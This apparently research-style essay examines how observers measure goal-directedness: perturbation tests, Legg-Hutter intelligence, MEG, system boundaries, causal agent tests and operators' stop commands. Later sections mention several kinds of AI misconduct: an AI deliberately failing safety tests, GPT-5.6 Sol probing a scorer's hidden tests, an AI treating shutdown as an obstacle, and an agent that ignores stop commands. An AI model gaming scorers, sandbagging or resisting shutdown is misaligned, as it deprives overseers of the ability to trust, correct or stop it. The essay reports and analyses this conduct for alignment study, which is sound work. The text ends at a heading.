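If an observer halves the excess $q - \sigma$, failures become about 1.4 times rarer in a system with two variables and roughly 800 trillion times rarer in one with 100. Random testing could therefore give the larger system a perfect score for any practical length of time, even though an opponent who knew which direction to push could still disrupt it.

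A worst-case score needs no weights, but it still depends on the list of perturbations. For the car, it is 0.10 with any mix that contains both pushes and memory faults. Adding the removal of the engine would lower it to 0, and every system would fail if the list were long enough. The stability threshold also requires comparing the sizes of different perturbations. Klinshov and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance and say that other measures would work too. For the car, someone would have to decide whether changing one bit of memory is a smaller disturbance than a push of two metres.

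### How long the observer waits and how often the disturbance returns

The time limit $h$ affects how many perturbations count as recoveries. Suppose the car recovers from 98% of pushes within an hour but from only 60% within five minutes, because it takes time to find a new route. With 95% pushes and a five-minute limit,

$$R = 0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.575$$

This assumes that the 10% of memory faults from which the car recovers don't slow it down. The car now fails a test that it previously passed with a score of 0.936.

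A short limit can also make a system look better than it is. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied simple models of running, each a body bouncing along on a springy leg. A controller chooses the angle of the leg before each landing, and the runner fails if its body hits the ground or it starts moving backwards. They point out that a runner can be in a state from which it can complete another step but will fail later whatever angles the controller chooses. An observer who checked only after one step would record a recovery. Such states hardly ever occurred in the two models they examined, so a one-step test would have been nearly as good as a long one, but there is no reason to expect this of every system.

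Disturbances may also recur within a run. The square-root program takes about 840 steps to get from 1.0 to within a millionth of $\sqrt{2}$. It succeeds if someone resets the estimate to 1.0 once, early in a run of 5,000 steps, but never reaches the target if someone resets it every 500 steps. With a reset every 1,000 steps, an observer who looks at step 4,900 records a success and one who looks at step 4,500 records a failure. The list of perturbations has the same single entry in all these tests, so the observer has to state how often a perturbation occurs during a run as well as its share of the list.

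### The objection that the perturbation clause is redundant

The review beneath Flint's essay argues that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin of attraction, the system must still reach the target, because the basin is the set of states from which it does so. If the perturbation takes the system outside the basin, the definition doesn't require it to reach the target.

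The objection is correct for a single push to a system whose complete state the observer knows. Choosing perturbations is then the same as choosing starting states, and $R$ is the share of those states, weighted by the observer, that lie in the basin. Interrupting runs halfway doesn't make the test more demanding if the interruptions lead only to states already on the list of starting states. How demanding the test is depends on how much of the basin's surroundings the list covers, and with what weights.

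But observers rarely know the complete state. An AI agent that starts on a particular square of a maze has no record of earlier moves. If somebody moves it to that square halfway through a run, its record of moves no longer fits its position, and it may act differently. An observer who describes the state only by the square would treat these two situations as one. The objection also doesn't cover a recurring reset, or a change that alters how the system develops from then on, such as the open window in the first section. Observers also usually don't know where the basin ends, and perturbing the system is one way to find out.

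The reviewer of *The ground of optimization* mainly objects that its definition leaves out learning. By Flint's definition, the reviewer argues, bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for a higher temperature. An agent can also steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. To test for this ability, an observer has to vary the rules of the environment as well as the system's position in it. The reviewer mentions a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg that already does this.

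### Weighting every environment by its simplicity

Legg and Marcus Hutter set out that definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It seems to spare the observer the choice of perturbations, because it puts the agent in every environment that a computer program can specify and gives simpler environments more weight. In each environment the agent receives rewards, and its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

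$V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards usually counting for less. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, so the weights follow the same rule as the simplicity prior for goals in the previous section. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the result as biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. An agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments that need at most 100 bits, even though almost all environments need more.

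As with goals, the number of bits depends on the programming language, so someone must choose a reference machine, formally a universal Turing machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much depends on this choice. They call a weighted sum of environments a universal mixture, written $\xi$, if every environment in a very broad class has a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. (The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.) A policy's intelligence score is its expected reward in the mixture. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. Their theorem is as follows:

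For every computable policy $\pi$, every universal mixture $\xi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ under which $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action after any history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and satisfies

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$$

A history records everything the agent has done and observed so far. It is consistent with $\pi$ if the agent has always acted as $\pi$ prescribes. $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ is the reward the agent can expect under $\xi$ if it keeps following $\pi$.

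The proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent does anything else, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They give this environment a weight of $1/2$ and the original mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then after any history in which the agent has followed $\pi$, the probability that it is in the punishing environment is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%. Doing something else can then earn at most 0.0099 on average, while following $\pi$ earns more than 0.01. The punishing environment and the original mixture look identical as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so it never discovers whether the punishment is real.

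Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ for which every optimal policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of what $\pi$ earns in every environment. This includes $\xi'$ itself, so under those weights $\pi$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Even a program that repeats the same action forever scores close to the maximum with a suitable reference machine. Conversely, AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes the score for one reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the observer uses another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

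Their reference machines are contrived, and no sensible observer would put half the weight of a test on an environment that punishes every behaviour except one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports a practical version of the test, with programs drawn at random from a simple machine. Agents the researchers expected to be more intelligent got higher scores, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. The researchers tried only one basic machine, which they call a single data point, but it was the first they tried, so they did not select it for its results. Different sensible machines may therefore mostly lead to the same verdicts.

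But it is hard to say in general what makes a machine sensible. One could require that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine. Leike considers this requirement in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), but objects that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. Leike also explains why the problem is less serious for prediction. If a program only has to predict a sequence, a different machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its errors, because each wrong prediction gives it information. An agent that never tries an action doesn't get the information it would need to correct a mistaken belief about that action.

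### A mouse that always goes left

An observer doesn't need a contrived machine to get very different scores for one policy. Take a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, and measure it with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure from the previous section that scores how well a goal predicts behaviour. Let the cheese lie on the left in a share $p$ of the runs. The mouse then moves towards the cheese in a share $p$ of the runs as well, so the best model policy for "get the cheese" goes towards it with probability $p$. The score is

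$$\mathrm{MEG} = \log 2 + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

| Cheese on the left | MEG for "get the cheese" | MEG for "end up on the left" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% of runs | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 90% of runs | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 100% of runs | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the observer places the cheese at random, the mouse has no measurable tendency to seek it. When the cheese is always on the left, the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum. In the 80% row it scores 0.19, the same as the mouse in the previous section that noticed where the cheese was and went to it four times out of five. An observer who saw only the score couldn't distinguish a mouse that often follows the cheese from one that ignores it.

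MacDermott and colleagues warn that a MEG score can change with the conditions in which the observer measures it, because MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in those conditions. They add that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. Suppose two mice always go left, except that one of them turns right at the first junction. If one branch leads to a room where the cheese is always on the left and the other to a room where it moves around, only one of the mice will seem to be after cheese. The mice are in different conditions because of their own first moves, not because the observer chose different conditions for them.

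MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how a system responds to interventions might separate its true goals from spurious ones, which predict its behaviour only in particular conditions. They leave this to future work. A single intervention is enough for the always-left mouse, because the cheese can be in only two places and moving it to the right would show that the mouse ignores it.

### GPT-OSS-20B in larger and denser mazes

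In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the choice of perturbations affected the result for an actual language model. GPT-OSS-20B's performance did not change significantly after rotations and other changes that left a maze equally hard. Those changes test whether the model depends on a particular layout, such as a goal in the bottom right corner.

Arghal and colleagues also varied the difficulty, using square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each. They measured accuracy as the share of moves that lay on a shortest path to the goal. From the smallest grids to the largest, accuracy was 97.3%, 95.2%, 84.1%, 79.4% and 78.7%. As wall density increased, it fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest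 mazes.

An observer who used only the two smallest grid sizes, equally often, would report an accuracy of 96%, while one who used the two largest would report 79%. If the pass mark were 90%, the model would pass the first test and fail the second. In both tests, the observer could also report that rotating the grids made no significant difference. The model may be less accurate on hard grids because it lacks ability rather than because it pursues the goal less strongly, but the mix of grids changes the result in either case.

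The useless key was a different kind of perturbation, because it neither blocked the way nor made the shortest path longer. The model picked it up in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues also found that 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often random mistakes would go towards the key. For example, if the key lay in the opposite direction from the goal on an open floor, every wrong move would be towards the key.

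The maze with two equally short paths provides better evidence, because the model could take the key without a detour. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the paths would do so in about half. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the instruction to reach the goal. An observer who tested only rotations and reflections would not have found the preference for the key.

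The researchers also never tested a perturbation that hides part of the grid from the model. Arghal and colleagues report that language-model agents, including the most advanced ones they tried, did poorly when they could see only part of a grid and often revisited the same places. The researchers had good reason to exclude such grids, because failures on them would have been hard to interpret. But their finding that the model is robust applies only to mazes it can see completely.

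### What a test shows about conditions outside it

A simple inequality describes how far a score carries over to a different mix of perturbations. If no perturbation is more than $k$ times as likely in the new mix as in the old one, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $k$:

$$1 - R_{\text{new}} \le k\,(1 - R_{\text{old}})$$

If a system passes 300 independent runs without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident that its failure rate under the tested mix of perturbations is below 1%. In a new mix where no perturbation is more than five times as likely as it was in the tested mix, the failure rate would then be below 5%.

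This guarantee weakens quickly for the self-driving car. When 95% of the perturbations are pushes, the car's failure rate is 0.064. When only 20% are pushes, memory faults are 16 times as common, so the inequality guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 1.02, which is already true of any rate. The actual rate is 0.724. If the original test contained no memory faults, no value of $k$ would be large enough, and the score would put no limit on how often the car fails after a memory fault.

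The inequality also assumes that the system responds to each perturbation the same way inside and outside the test. Arghal and colleagues note that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend might violate this assumption, since it could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that served those goals.

Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved more general limits on what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, differences between the agent's internal model of the world and the actual environment, and shifts to conditions unlike those observed, strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. Suppose one mouse always goes left because it likes the left side, and another because it wants cheese and believes the cheese is always there. While the cheese stays on the left, the two behave identically. If the observer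 moves the cheese to the right and neither mouse can see or smell it from the starting point, both will still go left. The observer can expect them to behave differently only after they have had a chance to discover where the cheese is now.

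## Where the system ends and its environment begins

In some situations, an observer can reverse the verdict by moving the boundary between the system and its environment, while keeping the target and the perturbations the same. This problem did not arise with the mouse. The mouse was the system, the cheese and the grid were its environment, and few observers would place the boundary anywhere else.

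### Ten molecules and a demon

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, discusses a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them, and a demon opens the door only for molecules coming from the right. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up in the left chamber. If someone pushed a few of them back to the right, the demon would sort them again. An observer who couldn't see the demon might say that the gas wants to shrink, and Samengo thinks this would describe its behaviour rather accurately.

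Samengo argues that a system behaves in a goal-directed way exactly when its entropy, the observer's uncertainty about its state, falls, because many starting states then lead to few end states. Samengo gives no numbers, but if there are ten molecules and each starts on the left or the right, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely arrangements. An observer needs 10 bits (the answers to ten yes-or-no questions) to specify one of them. When the demon has finished, only one arrangement is possible, so the entropy has fallen from 10 bits to 0.

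But the demon can't sort the molecules without finding out where they are. Suppose its memory is blank at first, and it records which side each molecule started on. At the end, the memory could contain any of 1,024 records.

| Inside the boundary | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|
| Gas only | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Demon's memory only | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Gas and memory | 10 bits | 10 bits |

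The total stays at 10 bits because the laws of physics are reversible at the most detailed level. Two different starting states of a closed system never lead to the same end state, so 1,024 starting states must lead to 1,024 different end states. The demon has moved the information about the molecules from the gas to its memory.

In a perturbation test of the gas alone, the target set $T$ is one arrangement out of 1,024 and the score $R$ is 1, so the gas counts as goal-directed. If the boundary also encloses the memory, the gas still always ends up on the left. But the gas and memory together have as many end states as starting states, so the target is no longer small and the combined system doesn't count as goal-directed.

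The memory also limits how many perturbations the gas can recover from. Each time someone scatters the molecules, the demon needs another 10 bits. With a memory of 30 bits, it can sort the gas at the beginning and after two perturbations, but not after a third unless something erases the old records. Erasing them takes energy, which ends up in the surroundings as heat. Samengo concludes that any agent that repeatedly reaches its goal needs something like a metabolism, with a supply of order (for an animal, glucose and oxygen) and a way to remove waste.

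Samengo also concludes that purposeful agents exist only because observers create them by choosing the agents' borders. A plant seems to build itself up every year because observers count what grows in spring as part of the plant and leave out what it drops in autumn.

But Samengo gives observers only part of the credit ("Merits are shared"), because evolution goes on whether or not anyone divides its products into agents. An observer must also check that a system reaches the same end from many different starts, since a single trip from one place to another doesn't show that a car can drive itself. And an observer can be wrong about an agent. Samengo imagines that the demon takes weekends off. If the door stands open while it is away and the demon sorts quickly on its return, someone who looks at a random moment finds the gas on the left about five times in seven, a score of 0.71. The description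 "the gas wants to shrink" then predicts the gas's behavior well on weekdays and badly on weekends.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Samengo draws. One country can export more than it imports although the world as a whole cannot, but this doesn't mean that trade surpluses exist only in the minds of economists. Similarly, the entropy of the gas does fall, although the entropy of the gas and memory together does not. Her criterion is also very permissive. Coffee cools to room temperature whether it starts at 60 degrees or 90, so by this criterion it has a goal. Samengo accepts that even a trivial local fall in entropy lets an observer ascribe a goal, but she adds that observers usually don't bother when the source of the order is obvious, as it is with coffee in a cool room.

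### Flint's closed systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint requires an optimizing system to contain both what does the optimizing and what it acts on, so that nobody mistakes an inert object for an optimizer when something outside is pushing it around. Flint would therefore study the gas and the demon together. His essay builds on *Embedded Agency*, where Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment.

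Filan notes that a careless definition might classify the human liver as an optimizer for making money, because a person whose liver fails will soon stop earning it. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to reaching a high bank balance. This system needs the liver, but Flint thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

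A tree is harder still to divide. If someone cuts it off at the base, it can grow a new trunk. Its DNA might look like the part that controls the rest, but every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and nutrients the tree collects. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it isn't part of this one. By contrast, when a robot carries a vase across a room, the two are easy to tell apart. If someone moves the vase, the robot fetches it, whereas a small fault in the robot can end the task. Flint calls this separability "duality" and treats it as a matter of degree.

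Enclosing everything creates a difficulty of its own, because the reversibility that kept the gas and memory at 10 bits applies to every closed system. Let $A$ be the set of starting states, described down to the last particle and all equally likely. Different starting states lead to different end states, so if a share $R$ of them end in the target set, then

$$|T| \ge R\,|A|$$

When a closed system is described in complete detail, different starting states lead to different end states. A target that the system always reaches is therefore at least as large as the set of starting states, and can't meet Flint's requirement that the target be small. A ball rolling into a valley meets the requirement only if the observer counts the ball's position and ignores the molecules in the ground that it warmed on the way down, whose motion still carries a trace of where the ball started. Flint's observer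 must decide which features of the state to count, but doesn't have to decide which part of the system is the agent.

Declining to single out a part also creates a practical problem, because people often have to make decisions about one component. A company decides whether to release an AI model, and a customer may replace one model with another inside the same product. If the verdict covers the model, the software around it, its users and the internet together, neither can learn from it whether the model directs the system or is merely necessary to it, as a liver is to a person.

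Swapping parts between systems can provide some of the missing information. Transplanting a banker's liver into a monk won't give the monk the banker's goals. But if engineers copy the memory of a robot that carries vases to the window into an identical robot that carries them to the door, the second robot will start going to the window, because the memory contains the target. Flint describes a similar idea, retargetability, in which a tiny change to a robot's memory can give the system a new target and leave it as robust as before. He suggests that such changes may point to something like an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that it isn't clear how to locate a decision-maker this way, since a change to almost any part of a system affects the outcome. Reshaping the valley, for example, also changes where the ball in it comes to rest.

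### Moving the line through an agent

Observers who agree that there is an agent may still reasonably draw its boundary in different places. Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency is relative to such choices. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, and report that Anna Harutyunyan, in her essay *What Is an Agent?* (2020), finds it plausible to draw the boundary with the stick either inside or outside. Someone who feels for the kerb with a stick uses it almost like a longer arm, while someone who throws it for a dog does not. An observer who saws ten centimetres off the stick damages the system in the first case and changes its environment in the second.

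Researchers often avoid the problem of where a system ends by fixing its boundary before they start. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), for example, defines each of its simulated agents in advance as a set of elements. It acknowledges that a fuller account of agency would need a way to identify which elements make up the agent.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examined what depends on where we draw the border between agent and environment in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from experience which actions bring reward. A program that plays video games usually shrinks the image on the screen before it chooses a move. It makes the same moves whether we count the shrinking as part of the program, which then receives the full image, or as part of the environment, which then supplies a small one.

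Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, that occur equally often, and only one possible action. The action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell A from B and predicts 0.5 every time. If the step that blurs them together belongs to the environment, the program faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, and its prediction is exactly right. If the step belongs to the program, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A typical theorem in this field guarantees that the program's average reward will be at least

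$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best possible average reward, which is 0.5. $C$ describes how well the training data cover the available actions and is 1 when there is only one action. $\epsilon$ is the error due to imperfect learning, which Jiang sets to 0, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared error of the best prediction the program can make. With the blurring in the environment, the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. With the blurring in the program, it guarantees

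$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$$

which is worthless, because the reward is never negative. The program earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

Jiang lists other quantities that can change with the boundary, including the value of being in a given situation, the best policy and the best attainable reward. The average reward of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, does not change. The score $R$ is such an average, since it is the share of runs that end in the target. Observers who keep the same target, perturbations and time limit can therefore relabel parts as system or environment without affecting $R$. The gas and the demon got different verdicts because the new boundary also changed which states the observer counted.

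Scores that compare a system with the best it could have done are less stable. One example is MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. Suppose the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time makes mistakes because of poor eyesight. Its eyes indicate the wrong side in 20% of runs, and it always goes to the side they indicate. With the whole mouse inside the boundary, MEG for "get the cheese" is still 0.19 nats.

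Now put the eyes in the environment, so that the system is only the mouse's brain. The brain receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. No policy based on this signal can find the cheese more often than that, and the brain achieves the maximum by always following the signal. The model policy for perfect competence therefore predicts every choice with certainty, and the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \log 1 - \log 0.5 = 0.69$$

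This is the maximum. The mouse finds the cheese in 80% of runs with either boundary, so $R$ is 0.8 in both cases. The lower MEG score reflects how well the whole animal tracks the cheese, while the higher one reflects how consistently its brain acts on the information it gets.

Jiang also considers a boundary so far out that an agent playing a video game sees the computer's entire memory. That memory contains the state of the random number generator, so nothing in the game is random to the agent, and an optimal player would win every simulated coin toss. Jiang shows that demonstrations by such a player can be completely useless to a learner who sees only the screen.

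### A causal test that depends on its variables

Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test for finding agents. By their definition, a system is an agent if it would switch to another policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The observer in this causal test looks for a change in policy, whereas the observer in a perturbation test looks for an outcome that stays the same.

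Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, which is the variable $D$. The floor is icy, so its actual position $X$ matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

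$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities change places, and the mouse starts to choose left. It would also switch if the ice changed so that it usually slid the wrong way.

The experimenter then cuts individual causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is. From these results, the procedure labels $D$ as a decision and $U$ as the utility that the decision serves.

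But the labels depend on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues explain that if the model leaves out a utility, the procedure will assign that label to the variables that feed into it, and if the model leaves out a decision, the variables it directly affects will be labelled as decisions. For the mouse, these rules give the following results:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
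|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | choice | cheese |
| Position, cheese | position | cheese |
| Choice, position | choice | position |
| Choice | none | none |

The mouse is the same animal in all four rows, but in the third it appears to want to be on a particular square, and in the last there is no agent. An observer who records only which way the mouse chooses to go has no consequence to alter, and so can't find out whether the mouse would adapt.

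Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables. They recommend variables that matter to somebody, either in themselves or as a means of influence, and that an experimenter can measure and change. For anyone interested in what the mouse is after, this advice would rule out the last row but not the second or third.

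The verdict also depends on how far back in time the system extends. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by this test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy usually won't adapt once training has ended, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

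Language models may be an exception, because a user can tell them in words that something has changed. In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, for example, an experimenter could swap the effects of the left and right commands and explain the swap in the prompt. If GPT-OSS-20B then gave the opposite commands and still reached the goal, it would have adapted without retraining, which would be evidence that the finished model is an agent in this sense.

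Dividing a system into parts can also hide its goal. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. The causal test identifies two agents. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to follow the advice, so neither has reward as its goal. An observer who uses fewer variables and treats the pair as a unit finds one agent that acts on its surroundings to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. They warn against a third model that treats only the critic as an agent, because an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward.

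### A language model and its scaffold

An AI agent built on a language model can be divided in a similar way. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model memory and tools and calls it repeatedly. In the comments on Soares's essay about wanting, one reader argued that a language model could be an adequate tool for long tasks without wanting anything in Soares's behavioural sense. Another reader, trying to state the opposing case, replied that this may be true of the model but not of the whole agent. An observer who studies only the model's inputs and outputs may find no sign of wanting. If the observer also includes a scaffold that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step towards some end, the combined system may overcome one obstacle after another.

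Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer wants a piece of software to pass its tests and that someone has deliberately broken one file. In a single call, the model writes a correct repair 60% of the time. It then stops, whether or not the repair worked. The scaffold runs the tests and calls the model again if they fail, up to five times in all. If the attempts are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

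$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

With a pass mark of 0.9, a single call to the model fails the perturbation test, but the agent passes. The target is written in the scaffold, which checks the tests, while most of the skill is in the model. If the programmer changed the tests, the same model would help the agent pursue a different target.

The second reader added that developers have reason to give agents more and more freedom to act, because they want agents that can deal with more obstacles on their own. Developers might eventually build a system with dangerous capabilities without training a model that has goals of its own. The reader didn't think this outcome was likely, and saw strong forces against it and useful alternatives along the way.

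The argument shows that a verdict about a model doesn't carry over to an agent that contains it. Because it assumes a model without goals, it leaves open whether actual models have any. Observers can look for a model's own tendencies by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold and the task. If GPT-OSS-20B collected useless keys across many different games and scaffolds, the model would be the likely source of the habit.

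If an agent loses track of what it was doing after a disturbance, the cause may be a limitation of its memory system rather than weak goal-directedness. Observers can't avoid this problem by removing the scaffold altogether, because a model needs some software to pass on its moves in an interactive test.

### Many agents in one test

The boundary becomes harder to draw when several agents can communicate. Suppose testers give 700 language-model agents the same exercise and believe that each works alone in a sealed copy, but the agents can actually exchange messages.

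These testers have assumed a narrower environment than the real one. They leave the other agents out of both the system and its environment, which would make the results of a perturbation test hard to interpret. For example, if the testers withheld information to see how an agent coped, the agent might get it from another agent, and the testers would overestimate what it could do alone.

It is also unclear what to count as the system. An observer who studies one agent will treat the messages from the others as part of its environment. If someone shuts that agent down, it stops pursuing anything. An observer who studies all 700 will find that shutting down one of them makes little difference. The group can be far more reliable than its members even if they don't cooperate. If each of 700 agents had a 1% chance of reaching some target independently, the chance that at least one would succeed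 is

$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.999$$

(Agents that share messages are not independent, so their actual chance could be quite different.) With a pass mark of 0.9, each agent would fail the test, but the group would pass.

The causal test wouldn't settle whether to count one agent or 700. Kenton and colleagues found that when a robot and a person share the same utility, their procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent, which they hope to correct. If the 700 agents shared a goal, the procedure could merge them in the same way, whether or not they had ever communicated. The testers would learn more from a perturbation in which they blocked the messages between agents and ran the exercise again. If the agents continued towards the same end separately, it would make sense to describe them as many similar systems, but if they didn't, the group would be the better unit.

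Testers may also forget to assign the scorer, the software that decides whether a run has ended in the target set, to either the system or its environment. They think of it as measuring the agent from outside, but in one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, so the scorer was part of the environment it acted on.

An agent that probes a scorer may be trying to learn how it works or trying to get the answers. Testers could separate the two aims by giving the agent a full description of the scorer but no answers. An agent that only wanted to understand the scorer would then have no reason to keep probing it.

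## Whether human operators belong to the agent's environment

An AI agent's operator, the person who instructs, corrects or stops it while it works, is as hard to place as the scorer. An observer can place the operator outside the system with other potential obstacles, place them inside it as the agent's partner, or treat them as the person who decides what the target is. An instruction to stop means something different in each case, so whether an agent that obeys it passes a perturbation test may depend on which option the observer chooses.

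### Obstacle, partner or target-setter

An operator outside the system is part of the agent's environment. If the target is a finished task, a stop command makes it harder to reach, just as a closed road would, and an agent that carries on regardless scores higher. Soares ends *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* with this case. He imagines an AI that has become very good at removing obstacles. Its developers discover that it pursues neither the targets they trained it on nor the ones they asked for. When they try to shut it down, he writes, "that's just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench". "Wrench" is his term for an obstacle, from the expression about throwing a wrench into someone's plans.

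If the observer draws the boundary around the operator and the agent together, the stop command becomes an internal correction, just as the thermostat in the first section is part of the heating system when it switches off the boiler at 20.5 degrees. The perturbations are then whatever prompted the command, such as a misleading file or a misunderstood request, and an agent that ignores the operator makes the pair less robust. Flint suggested something similar in a reply to a reader of his essay. He proposed calling an AI aligned if adding it to the surroundings of a person who is trying to get something done changes only how quickly or reliably those surroundings reach the target, and not the target itself.

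The operator can also set the target. The command is then a form of retargeting, like the change to the vase-carrying robot's memory in the previous section. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint contrasts that robot with a ball in a valley, which isn't retargetable because no microscopic change will make it roll to a different place. A tree lies in between, because to make it grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the genetic code in all its cells at once.

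An instruction to a language-model agent has much the same effect as the change to the robot's memory. A few words give the agent a new target, and it then applies all its skill to that target. An observer who takes this view doesn't count a stop command as a disturbance, because the command replaces the old target and the agent succeeds if it stops.

### Two agents that differ only in obedience

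Suppose two agents work through the same list of tasks without ever making a mistake. In half the runs, the operator says "stop" midway. Agent A always obeys and agent B never does.

| Target | Runs counted | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks finished | all | 50% | 100% |
| What the operator last asked for | all | 100% | 50% |
| Either of these | only those without a stop command | 100% | 100% |

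With a pass mark of 0.9, A fails the test for "all tasks finished" and passes the test for "what the operator last asked for", although it behaved identically in both. A correctable agent can therefore look much less goal-directed than an uncorrectable one, or fully goal-directed, depending on whether the observer counts the operator as part of the environment. Someone who knows only that A failed can't tell whether it gives up easily or does exactly as it is told.

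As with any perturbation, the frequency of stop commands also affects the verdict. If the operator says "stop" in a share $s$ of the runs, the two scores of 50% become $1-s$. At $s = 0.05$ they are 95%, so both agents pass both tests, and an observer who rarely says "stop" will hardly notice the difference between them.

For the joint system, suppose that the operator has a reason to say "stop". In half of the runs the agent has misread the list, and the target is to end the run without doing any damage. If the operator notices every error, the pair with agent A scores 100% and the pair with agent B scores 50%. If the operator is distracted and notices only 80% of the errors, the pair with A scores

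$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

while the pair with B stays at 50%. Agent A hasn't changed, but its pair now only just passes, because the score also measures how attentive the operator is.

In the test as described so far, $T$ is a fixed set of end states. If the target is "what the operator last asked for", the observer needs a rule that assigns a target set to every instruction, and has to write it down before the runs begin. Stopping is also so easy that an agent that crashes whenever it receives a message midway would score 100%, just like A. The observer could expose such an agent by sometimes saying "skip to the last task" instead, since a crashed agent can't do that.

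An agent could also do well on this target by getting the operator to ask for something easy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley excludes this in his statement of the shutdown problem, which Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the press, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

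### Has the command changed the target?

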